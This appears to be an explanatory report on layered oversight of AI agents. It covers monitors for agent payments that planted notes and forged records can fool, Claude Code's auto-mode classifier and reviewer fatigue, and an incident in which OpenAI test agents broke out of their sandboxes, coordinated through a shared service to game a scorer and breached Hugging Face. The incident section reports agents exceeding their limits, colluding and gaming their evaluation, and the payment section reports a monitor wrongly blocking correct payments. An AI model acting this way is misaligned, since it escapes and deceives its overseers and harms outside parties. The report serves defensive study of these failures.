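In the study's opening example, an AI agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and several monitors decide whether the payment goes ahead. Suppose the monitors are three strong models that all read the e-mail containing the invoice. An attacker who forges the e-mail, replacing the supplier's bank account with their own, fools all three. Now suppose the company uses three cheaper models instead. One reads the e-mail, another reads the company's record of the supplier, and the third reads the supplier's online portal. The forged e-mail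 fools only the first model. The other two find a different account number and reject the payment.

### The same idea in accounting

Accountants have long divided the work of making a payment among several people. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids giving one employee the authority to issue a purchase order, match it with proof of delivery, match the vendor's invoice and authorise the payment. US defence purchasing guidance, *2-10. Separation of Duties*, says this keeps errors and embezzlement from going undetected.

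These rules divide a task among different people. A related control, the three-way match, compares the purchase order, the delivery receipt and the invoice. Two honest clerks who rely on the same forged invoice will both approve it, but a clerk who checks the delivery receipt may notice that the goods never came. While Jing's four-role design borrowed the division among people, Zanolini borrows the practice of checking separate records. Zanolini doesn't claim this principle is new, but found only one earlier AI monitoring design that used it.

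### Twelve monitors and two ways to fool them

Zanolini built twelve monitors from four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model was used for three monitors, one reading the invoice e-mail, one the vendor record and one the portal. Each of these three sources gave the account and the amount, so any one of them was enough to check a payment. Every monitor also read the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's justification, a free-text note attached to the payment. The vendors and payments were invented.

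An attacker could change the details in a source, plant a note there, or plant a note in the justification. An attack on a source reached only the four monitors that read it, while a note in the justification reached all twelve. The attacker tried either to get a fraudulent payment approved (a miss) or to get a correct payment blocked (a false alarm), for example by planting a fake security notice that the vendor was under investigation.

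Zanolini ran a pilot and then a second study with new payments and attacks. Zanolini pre-registered both, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for passing before running any model. Each attack was repeated on 20 payments in the pilot and 40 in the second study. A monitor counted as fooled by an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of those payments. Later tests of larger models were not pre-registered.

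### Lists of monitors that can fail together

The error correlation φ describes only two layers, so a developer with twelve monitors also needs to know which larger groups can fail at once. Researchers in distributed computing use a fail-prone system, which is a list of the sets of components that may all fail together. From this list they can work out whether any approval rule is both safe, meaning it never approves a fraudulent invoice, and live, meaning it approves every correct one.

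The pilot used a single list of the sets of monitors that could fail together, whether by approving a fraud or by blocking a correct payment. If three models each read three sources, the nine monitors form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each source. An attack that fools one whole row and one whole column fools five monitors, so under a majority vote the fraud is paid. A better rule is to pay only if the approvers do not all fit inside one row and one column. The five fooled monitors do fit, so the fraud is not paid. If the same attack makes five monitors reject a correct payment, the other four form a two-by-two grid, which does not fit inside one row and one column, so the payment goes through. With a single list, a safe and live rule exists exactly when no two sets on the list together cover all the monitors.

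In the pilot, two sets did cover all twelve, which seemed to make any such rule impossible. Zanolini therefore cancelled the planned larger study, following the pre-registered criteria. But the monitors in both sets had blocked correct payments because of a note, and neither set had approved a fraud. The single list treated monitors that would wrongly refuse a payment as if they would also approve a fraudulent one.

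Zanolini therefore made two lists. Let A be any set of monitors that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, R any set that an attack can fool into blocking a correct payment, and M the set of all monitors. A safe and live rule exists if and only if

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and R

If one attack can fool a set of monitors A into approving a fraud, and another can fool a set R into blocking a correct payment, then at least one monitor must be outside both sets. Suppose instead that A and R together included every monitor. When an attack made R block a correct payment, only the monitors outside R would approve it, and all of those belong to A. An attack on A could make exactly the same monitors approve a fraud. The rule would receive the same verdicts in both cases, although it should approve only the correct payment.

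The three-by-three grid shows that the condition can hold even when counting votes fails. A forged invoice might lead all three monitors that read it to approve a fraud. In a separate case, a note in the justification might make models 1 and 2 block a correct payment, whatever source they read.

| | Reads the invoice | Reads the vendor record | Reads the portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Approves the fraud, blocks the correct payment | Blocks both | Blocks both |
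| Model 2 | Approves the fraud, blocks the correct payment | Blocks both | Blocks both |
| Model 3 | Approves both | Approves only the correct payment | Approves only the correct payment |

The two fooled sets together contain seven of the nine monitors, so the condition holds. But the fraud and the correct payment each get three approvals, so no vote threshold can separate them. Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help either if the attacker can choose which source to forge and which two models to persuade. All three monitors that approve the fraud read the invoice, while the three that approve the correct payment each read a different source. A rule that requires approvals from monitors reading at least two different sources would therefore block the fraud and allow the correct payment.

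If the note also persuaded the model 3 monitors that read the vendor record and the portal, only a monitor that reads the invoice would still approve the correct payment. The condition would then fail, and no rule would be both safe and live.

### What fooled the monitors

In the second study, the largest sets of monitors fooled into approving fraud were exactly the three groups whose members shared a source. Monitors that read more than one source approved about 0.1% of 3,120 attempted frauds.

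The design guarantees part of this result, since a forged record can't fool a monitor that never reads it. But two findings could have turned out differently. A forged source fooled all four models that read it, so using models from four developers gave no protection. Notes in the justification could have fooled every monitor, but they almost never got a fraud approved. The most successful note got its target monitor to approve 8.3% of the frauds used to develop the note.

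Zanolini also calculated φ for each pair of monitors under attack. Pairs that shared a source tended to have a higher φ (a rank correlation of 0.698), while sharing a model family made almost no difference (0.010). Errors on unattacked payments did not help predict which monitors would fail together under attack (−0.113), so a developer who measured φ only on ordinary payments could not have foreseen those joint failures.

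A shared base model mattered much more in the experiments on AI judges, probably because the task was different. Comparing an account number with a record is easy for all four models, so they make few mistakes of their own, and most of the joint failures come from the evidence.

Some models were more susceptible to blocking notes than others. All 38 notes aimed at one or two model families made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments, whichever family the attacker had targeted. Seventeen of the notes worked on Qwen, nine on Llama, and none on Gemma, the smallest model. Hiding the justification from the monitors removed nearly all of the effect.

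Larger models were just as easy to fool with forged records. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each accepted a forged source when it was the only one they read. They were much better at ignoring planted notes, and only one note worked, against Argon. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than the twelve monitors, refused correct payments in 45% of its verdicts when the justification contained a planted note. Most of these notes were written to fool the small models. When DeepSeek wrote new notes for Opus, none of 640 verdicts on new payments changed, although a better-funded attacker might do better.

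### Counting sources instead of votes

The second study compared approval rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to choose their settings.

| Rule for the twelve monitors | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers must read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's earlier accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least five of twelve approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
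| A majority approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote was the best vote-counting rule, but it blocked 6.5 percentage points more correct payments than the two-source rule (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). Most of the correct payments in this test came with an attack meant to block them, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary business.

The two-source rule needs no training, whereas the weights in the vote have to be learned from earlier attacks. But the rule's advantage was smaller, between 3.6 and 5.3 points, in a further test where Zanolini held back all the notes aimed at one model family when choosing the settings. In three of four cases, it was below the five points that Zanolini had set as a meaningful difference.

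The rule also has little margin for error, because one forged source and one mistaken approval from a monitor that reads another source are enough to let a fraudulent payment through. A stricter version requires, for every source, at least two approvals from monitors that don't read it. In the test, this version let no fraudulent payments through but blocked 13.2% of correct ones.

### The attack that no rule could handle

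The condition failed the pre-registered worst-case test, which required it to hold for every attack. One note, which the attacker had developed against Gemma, made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The other two, a Qwen monitor and a Gemma monitor, both read the invoice. Since a forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, no rule for these twelve monitors can be both safe and live. Six other notes were designed to break the condition by persuading two model families at once, but none of them broke it. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result.

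The plan also included a second pool with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment with the vendor record. This engine helps because a planted note can't change its result, whereas Yang's rules helped because they missed different actions than the judges did. With the note that had broken the condition, the rule engine and the two invoice readers still approve the payment, so it has approvers from two sources. With the rule engine, the condition held for every attack in the study. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

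Even with the rule engine, an attacker who forged the vendor record and persuaded all the language models at once could still block a correct payment. To keep paying correct invoices when an attacker can forge b records, a company needs 2b + 1 monitors that each read a separate record and that an attacker cannot persuade with a note. At least b + 1 of them then approve a correct payment, while forged records can produce at most b approvals for a fraud. If the attacker can forge one record, the company needs three such monitors.

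Zanolini concedes that three rule engines reading three structured records could do this whole task without a language model. But in practice the invoice is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so something has to find the account number in ordinary text before the rule engines can use it.

The lists of fooled sets also include only the combinations of monitors that the tested attacks fooled. When Zanolini reused 18 notes from the pilot, one of them fooled a combination that no attack in the second study had. The prompt may have affected the results too. With the original prompt, Llama approved six of 20 plain frauds when it read the vendor record, so Zanolini rewrote the prompt before testing any attacks. The new wording probably helped to confine mistaken approvals to monitors that read the forged source.

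### How often independent records exist

The two-source rule fails if one attack can corrupt both sources. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the earlier design that Zanolini found, therefore counts the fewest organisations or systems an attacker must corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If the United Nations puts a company on its sanctions list and two countries copy the entry, the count is one, because corrupting the UN list is enough to affect all three lists.

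If two independent sources disagree, a monitor can detect a problem but can't determine which source to trust. With three, it can rely on the two that agree, if the attacker controls only one. In a simulated payment task with five sources, four of the five models tested made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks when the agent was unprotected. With the design by Pandey and colleagues, the agent made none, although the attacker in this test did not adapt to the design.

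Three independent sources are uncommon. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, about 25% were sanctioned by at least two separate authorities and 15% by at least three. These figures may be too high, because some authorities rely on the same underlying information. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three separate confirmations of where their code came from, but two of the three always depended on the code-hosting site GitHub, so no package had three independent confirmations. When a payment detail has only one source, the design relies on records that it assumes an attacker can't alter, such as a list of accounts the company has already approved.

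*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI reviewers that vote on changes to computer systems. In its simulation, an unsafe change passes if two of three reviewers approve it. When all three read the same faulty evidence, the change passes 97.3% of the time if they are copies of one model and 96.8% if they are different models. When three copies read separate evidence, it passes only 6.7% of the time. But He and Yu set the reviewers' error rates themselves and left out mistakes that copies of one model would share, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't test it on real models.

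They also prove that adding reviewers can't make a vote more resistant to shared faults if the required number of approvals stays the same, because any group that could approve the change before can still approve it.

### Actions with no independent record

Some actions other than payments can also be checked against several records. In one of He and Yu's proposed tests, an agent wants to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, but the network traffic and the database's own status show active connections. In the earlier example of the agent tidying a folder, separate monitors reading records like these might have saved the shared database.

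There is no comparable record of whether an e-mail to a customer is tactful or whether an answer about a toxin is dangerous. Competent monitors may disagree about such cases, and the theory then requires a stronger condition: no three sets on the list of monitors that could fail together may, combined, include every monitor. Zanolini did not test any such tasks.

Dividing the evidence can make judgements worse, as Anthropic found with its separate input and output classifiers. In the payment study, each monitor's source was enough to check the payment, so a developer who gives each monitor only a fragment of the evidence shouldn't expect the same benefit.

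Independent records also don't show whether anyone should have requested the payment. If an attacker takes over an employee's account and requests a payment that matches every record, all the monitors may approve it.

### The cost of giving every monitor a veto

If every monitor can block a payment, a fraudulent payment has to get past all of them, but an attacker can stop a correct payment by fooling only one. This is why requiring all twelve small monitors to approve blocked 99.3% of the correct payments in the test.

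Better models only partly solve the problem. Zanolini also tested a pool in which Opus and Astra each read the three sources. None of the planted notes worked on either model, but a rule requiring every monitor's approval still blocked 31.0% of correct payments, because an attacker could put a wrong account number in one source and the monitors reading that source would then refuse. The two-source rule blocked no correct payments in this test and allowed no fraudulent ones.

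A cautious monitor can cause the same trouble without being tricked into following an instruction. In one test, the model that was supposed to write a deceptive note refused, and the software put its refusal into the invoice e-mail. Opus treated the refusal as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments that contained the same sentence, even though the payment details matched. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none of them.

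Suppose a rule engine approves every correct payment, while two language models reading other sources each wrongly refuse 30% of them, independently of each other. If all three must approve, 49% of correct payments go through (0.7 × 0.7). If two approvals are enough, a correct payment fails only when both language models refuse it, so 91% go through (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

However, an attacker who forges two of the three sources can get a fraudulent payment past the two-source rule even if the third monitor detects it. If each monitor had a veto, the third could block the payment. Giving every layer a veto therefore makes more sense when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a request for help making a dangerous toxin. False alarms matter more for routine payments. Zanolini recommends sending a payment to a person when it lacks approvals from two sources, so the choice of rule also determines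 how many payments that person must review.

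## Human approval and automated approval in Claude Code

Zanolini's advice to send doubtful payments to a person helps only if that person examines them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers evidence on whether people do. In its original setting, it asks the user to approve commands and file changes. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which AI models check the actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps.

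### What the automated checks read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. In the first, a probe scans what the agent reads, such as files, web pages and command output, for instructions that an attacker may have planted. When the probe detects any, it adds a warning to the text before the agent receives it, but doesn't block the text.

The second layer is a monitor, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. It judges actions before they run and can block them. The agent can read and search files without this check, and it can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier judges all other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, against more than twenty rules about what to block.

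The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the actions it proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. If a web page contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads them, but it can still block the action because the user didn't ask for it. Zanolini's monitors similarly benefited when he hid the agent's justification from them. Judging the action in a separate call should also limit self-attribution bias.

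The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic later gave the classifier some facts about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts supply some of the missing context without exposing the classifier to the agent's arguments.

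When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer method. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the process. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user's permission isn't enough in auto mode. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

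### False alarms and misses at launch

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
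|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40. But it can only release actions that the first stage has stopped, so it also increased misses. Anthropic made the same tradeoff in its chatbot classifiers.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

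In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not expect the agent to overwrite the record of earlier versions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 ambiguous prompts, which made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. The classifier never judges edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of all actions that changed something. An agent that lacked the usual command for deleting something could often get the same result by editing the file that recorded it.

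The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say that their tasks differ from Anthropic's and that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. Together, the results suggest that auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what the agent may do.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

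These figures don't show whether a person would have done better. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and approved or refused Claude Code's requests. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

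The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed 110 commands, a joint miss rate of 10.4%, compared with 9.5% if their misses were independent (86.4% × 11.0%). The error correlation is therefore

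φ = (0.1045 − 0.0952) / √(0.864 × 0.136 × 0.110 × 0.890) ≈ 0.09

Although φ was close to 0, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring their approval as well would have reduced the misses by about 5%. Fully independent testers with the same miss rate would have caught about 16, leaving 100, so the testers were a poor backup mainly because they missed so many dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have reduced the misses to about 46.

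The correlation is also less reassuring than it looks, because φ can't exceed about 0.14 when the miss rates are this unequal. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed. If each command was a separate test, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred studies. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

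The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar requests stop reading them closely. An attacker could exploit it by having an agent make many harmless requests first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers in this way.

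### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work without interruption, so someone else needs to repeat the study. The testers also had little reason to care about the outcome, because the projects weren't their own. A developer who might lose a week's work would probably read more carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this. It examined studies of whether people rely too much on AI advice, and in the seven where experts did tasks like those in their real jobs, overreliance was much weaker or absent.

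A second problem is that the staged commands were clearly dangerous, so they tested whether users were paying attention but gave them little chance to use what they knew about their own work. The classifier's 116 misses at launch mostly involved misjudging consent, and users know better than anyone what they meant. An attentive user might catch many more than six of those misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks. A model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often such harm occurs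 in either mode overall.

Anthropic's evidence on planted instructions is even less useful for judging the value of the checks. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for the checks to stop.

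Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier initially missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment, it missed 7% in a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but they aren't necessarily careless, because most requests are for routine commands. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users' choice of settings is stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without auto mode, these users' commands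 would often run with no review at all.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern software design rather than safety, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But the rejections do show that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the user wants done in language they understand, while a command may make sense only to someone who remembers the commands before it.

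In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found the same preference in interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into planning with the agent and reviewing its finished code, but rarely watched it work. Similarly, in a survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted the agent to check in at important milestones.

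But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan when reviewing the results and treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. If the agent departs from the plan, a developer who reviews only the plan won't notice. Something else has to check the actions, and the classifier could do that.

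### Automation bias

Automation bias, like fatigue, can lead people to approve bad actions. It is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an action in Claude Code also takes extra effort, because the user has to work out what else the agent should do, whereas approving takes one keystroke.

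People may not notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. This is a reason not to assume that developers would be vigilant on their own projects.

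*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve all 18 actions allowed 40% of the requests that overreached. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in that group allowed 46% of the overreaching requests.

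The model had flagged every overreaching action, which would be a perfect score if referrals counted as catches, but the person then approved almost half of them. If a classifier can only refer actions to a person, the pair may be much weaker than the classifier alone. If the classifier in Anthropic's study had sent the 937 commands it caught to the testers, and they had made the same decisions as before, only 137 would have been blocked.

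A warning might make people more careful than the testers were. Yan's participants, who faced more frequent overreach and far fewer requests, did much better than Anthropic's. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers might welcome.

Yan also let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request, and participants then approved 67% of the overreaching requests. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't judge its approval screen by asking users whether they feel in control.

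### Reviews that keep people attentive

Showing reviewers better evidence can help them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

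Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
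| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the short description, and someone with 200 requests a day might not read them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a clearer display that, according to Hossain and colleagues, helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

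Another approach is to ask the user for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures illustrate this. A user who has already answered 50 requests has about a 5% chance of blocking a dangerous command. Suppose a filter instead sends the user only a few commands, including 89% of the dangerous ones, and the user is still fresh enough to block 17% of those. The chance of blocking a dangerous command rises to 15%, which is still far below the 89% that the filter could block by itself.

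*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. The paper collects remedies from research on automation. For example, reviewers could record their own view before reading the agent's recommendation, or examine related actions together. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks and plant known errors to check who is still paying attention, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

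They also recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approval. Claude Code's user does benefit, because refusing a command delays work the user wants finished. Madison wanted officials to have a personal motive for resisting other branches, but the user's personal motives partly favor approval.

After repeated blocks, auto mode asks the user to decide whether a command should run. This user has answered few requests, so they should be less tired than the testers in Anthropic's study, and the blocks are a sign that something may be wrong. But the user may not have followed the agent's work for an hour, and the classifier might have refused the command they are asked to approve. The study doesn't cover this situation because its testers had no such warning.

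### Authority and knowledge of intent

The best argument for keeping a person in the process is that only the user can authorise an action, while the classifier has to infer from the user's messages what they have authorised. This argument holds regardless of how many dangerous commands people catch. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. The classifier can block such a choice as too uncertain, but the user can say which job they meant.

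The user is also the only one of these reviewers that Anthropic doesn't build, and may not share the errors common to Claude models.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human check needs authority, the right timing, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. A user who approves each command has the authority, timing and power, but often lacks an independent basis for judgement because the request shows little more than the command itself. The paper also distinguishes stopping an action from making an organisation answer for it. A classifier can stop an action, but if it allows the deletion of a shared database, people still have to explain the decision and repair the damage.

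None of this helps if users approve requests without reading them, so designers have to choose carefully what to ask. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the cases it can settle from its records and send the uncertain ones to people, with a note of what information is missing. In their tests, software that blocked both violations and uncertain cases without human involvement cut the share of attacks that led to unauthorised actions from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. It also blocked a few harmless tasks, which a person could have approved.

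Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When it launched auto mode, it conceded that the mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. The 13.6% figure suggests that few people check that carefully, at least on someone else's project.

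## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the case for outside reviewers

People can also notice a problem without stopping it. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about AI agents misusing internal software during a security test and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

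### From a message board to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. But all the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another notes on the package service. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file. By May 26 some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service, which led to the alert the next day. Staff who investigated the alert found agents using the service as a message board.

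The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. Responders then discovered the takeover, shut the service down and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about other activity inside OpenAI led its staff back to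 ExploitGym. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, so each company had held part of the evidence.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also believed that the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test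 had no such check.

### What each layer did

The table relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. METR had agreed not to assess how well the safeguards worked, so its report doesn't confirm this part of the account. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

| Layer | Purpose | In place? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own restraint | Keep agents within their task | Partly. The main model was a research prototype trained for persistence, and it ran without the instructions OpenAI gives its released products | Most agents on the message board joined the attack |
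| Cybersecurity classifiers | Detect and block dangerous hacking work | No. OpenAI turned them off to measure the models' full ability | Nothing |
| Review of risky actions by another model | Block an action or ask the user first | No | Nothing |
| Isolation | Keep agents apart and inside their sandboxes | Yes, but the agents shared the package service | Agents communicated through the service, and some broke out |
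| Network limits | Prevent unapproved internet access | Yes | Blocked a direct attempt, but not access through the package service |
| Monitor of written reasoning | Find signs of misconduct in what agents write as they work | Not on this evaluation | Nothing |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to unusual activity | Yes | Raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |
| Staff | Investigate alerts and stop dangerous runs | Yes | Let the June run continue, repaired the package service in July, and stopped the tests on July 20 |

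OpenAI later tested some of the missing layers. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its Codex coding agent could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. The reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These results suggest the missing layers would have helped a great deal, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

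### One shared service and several missing layers

The sandbox's isolation and the network limits both depended on the package service, so agents that exploited it could talk to one another and reach the internet. A diagram would have shown the sandbox and the network controls as two separate barriers, despite this shared point of failure.

Training was another common cause of failure, this time across hundreds of agents. OpenAI reviewed one of the main model's training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on. Some were rewarded for answers they got this way. The agents that set up the July message board had also trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet route existed. The repairs of July 5 and 6 closed particular routes but left the agents just as inclined to look for new ones.

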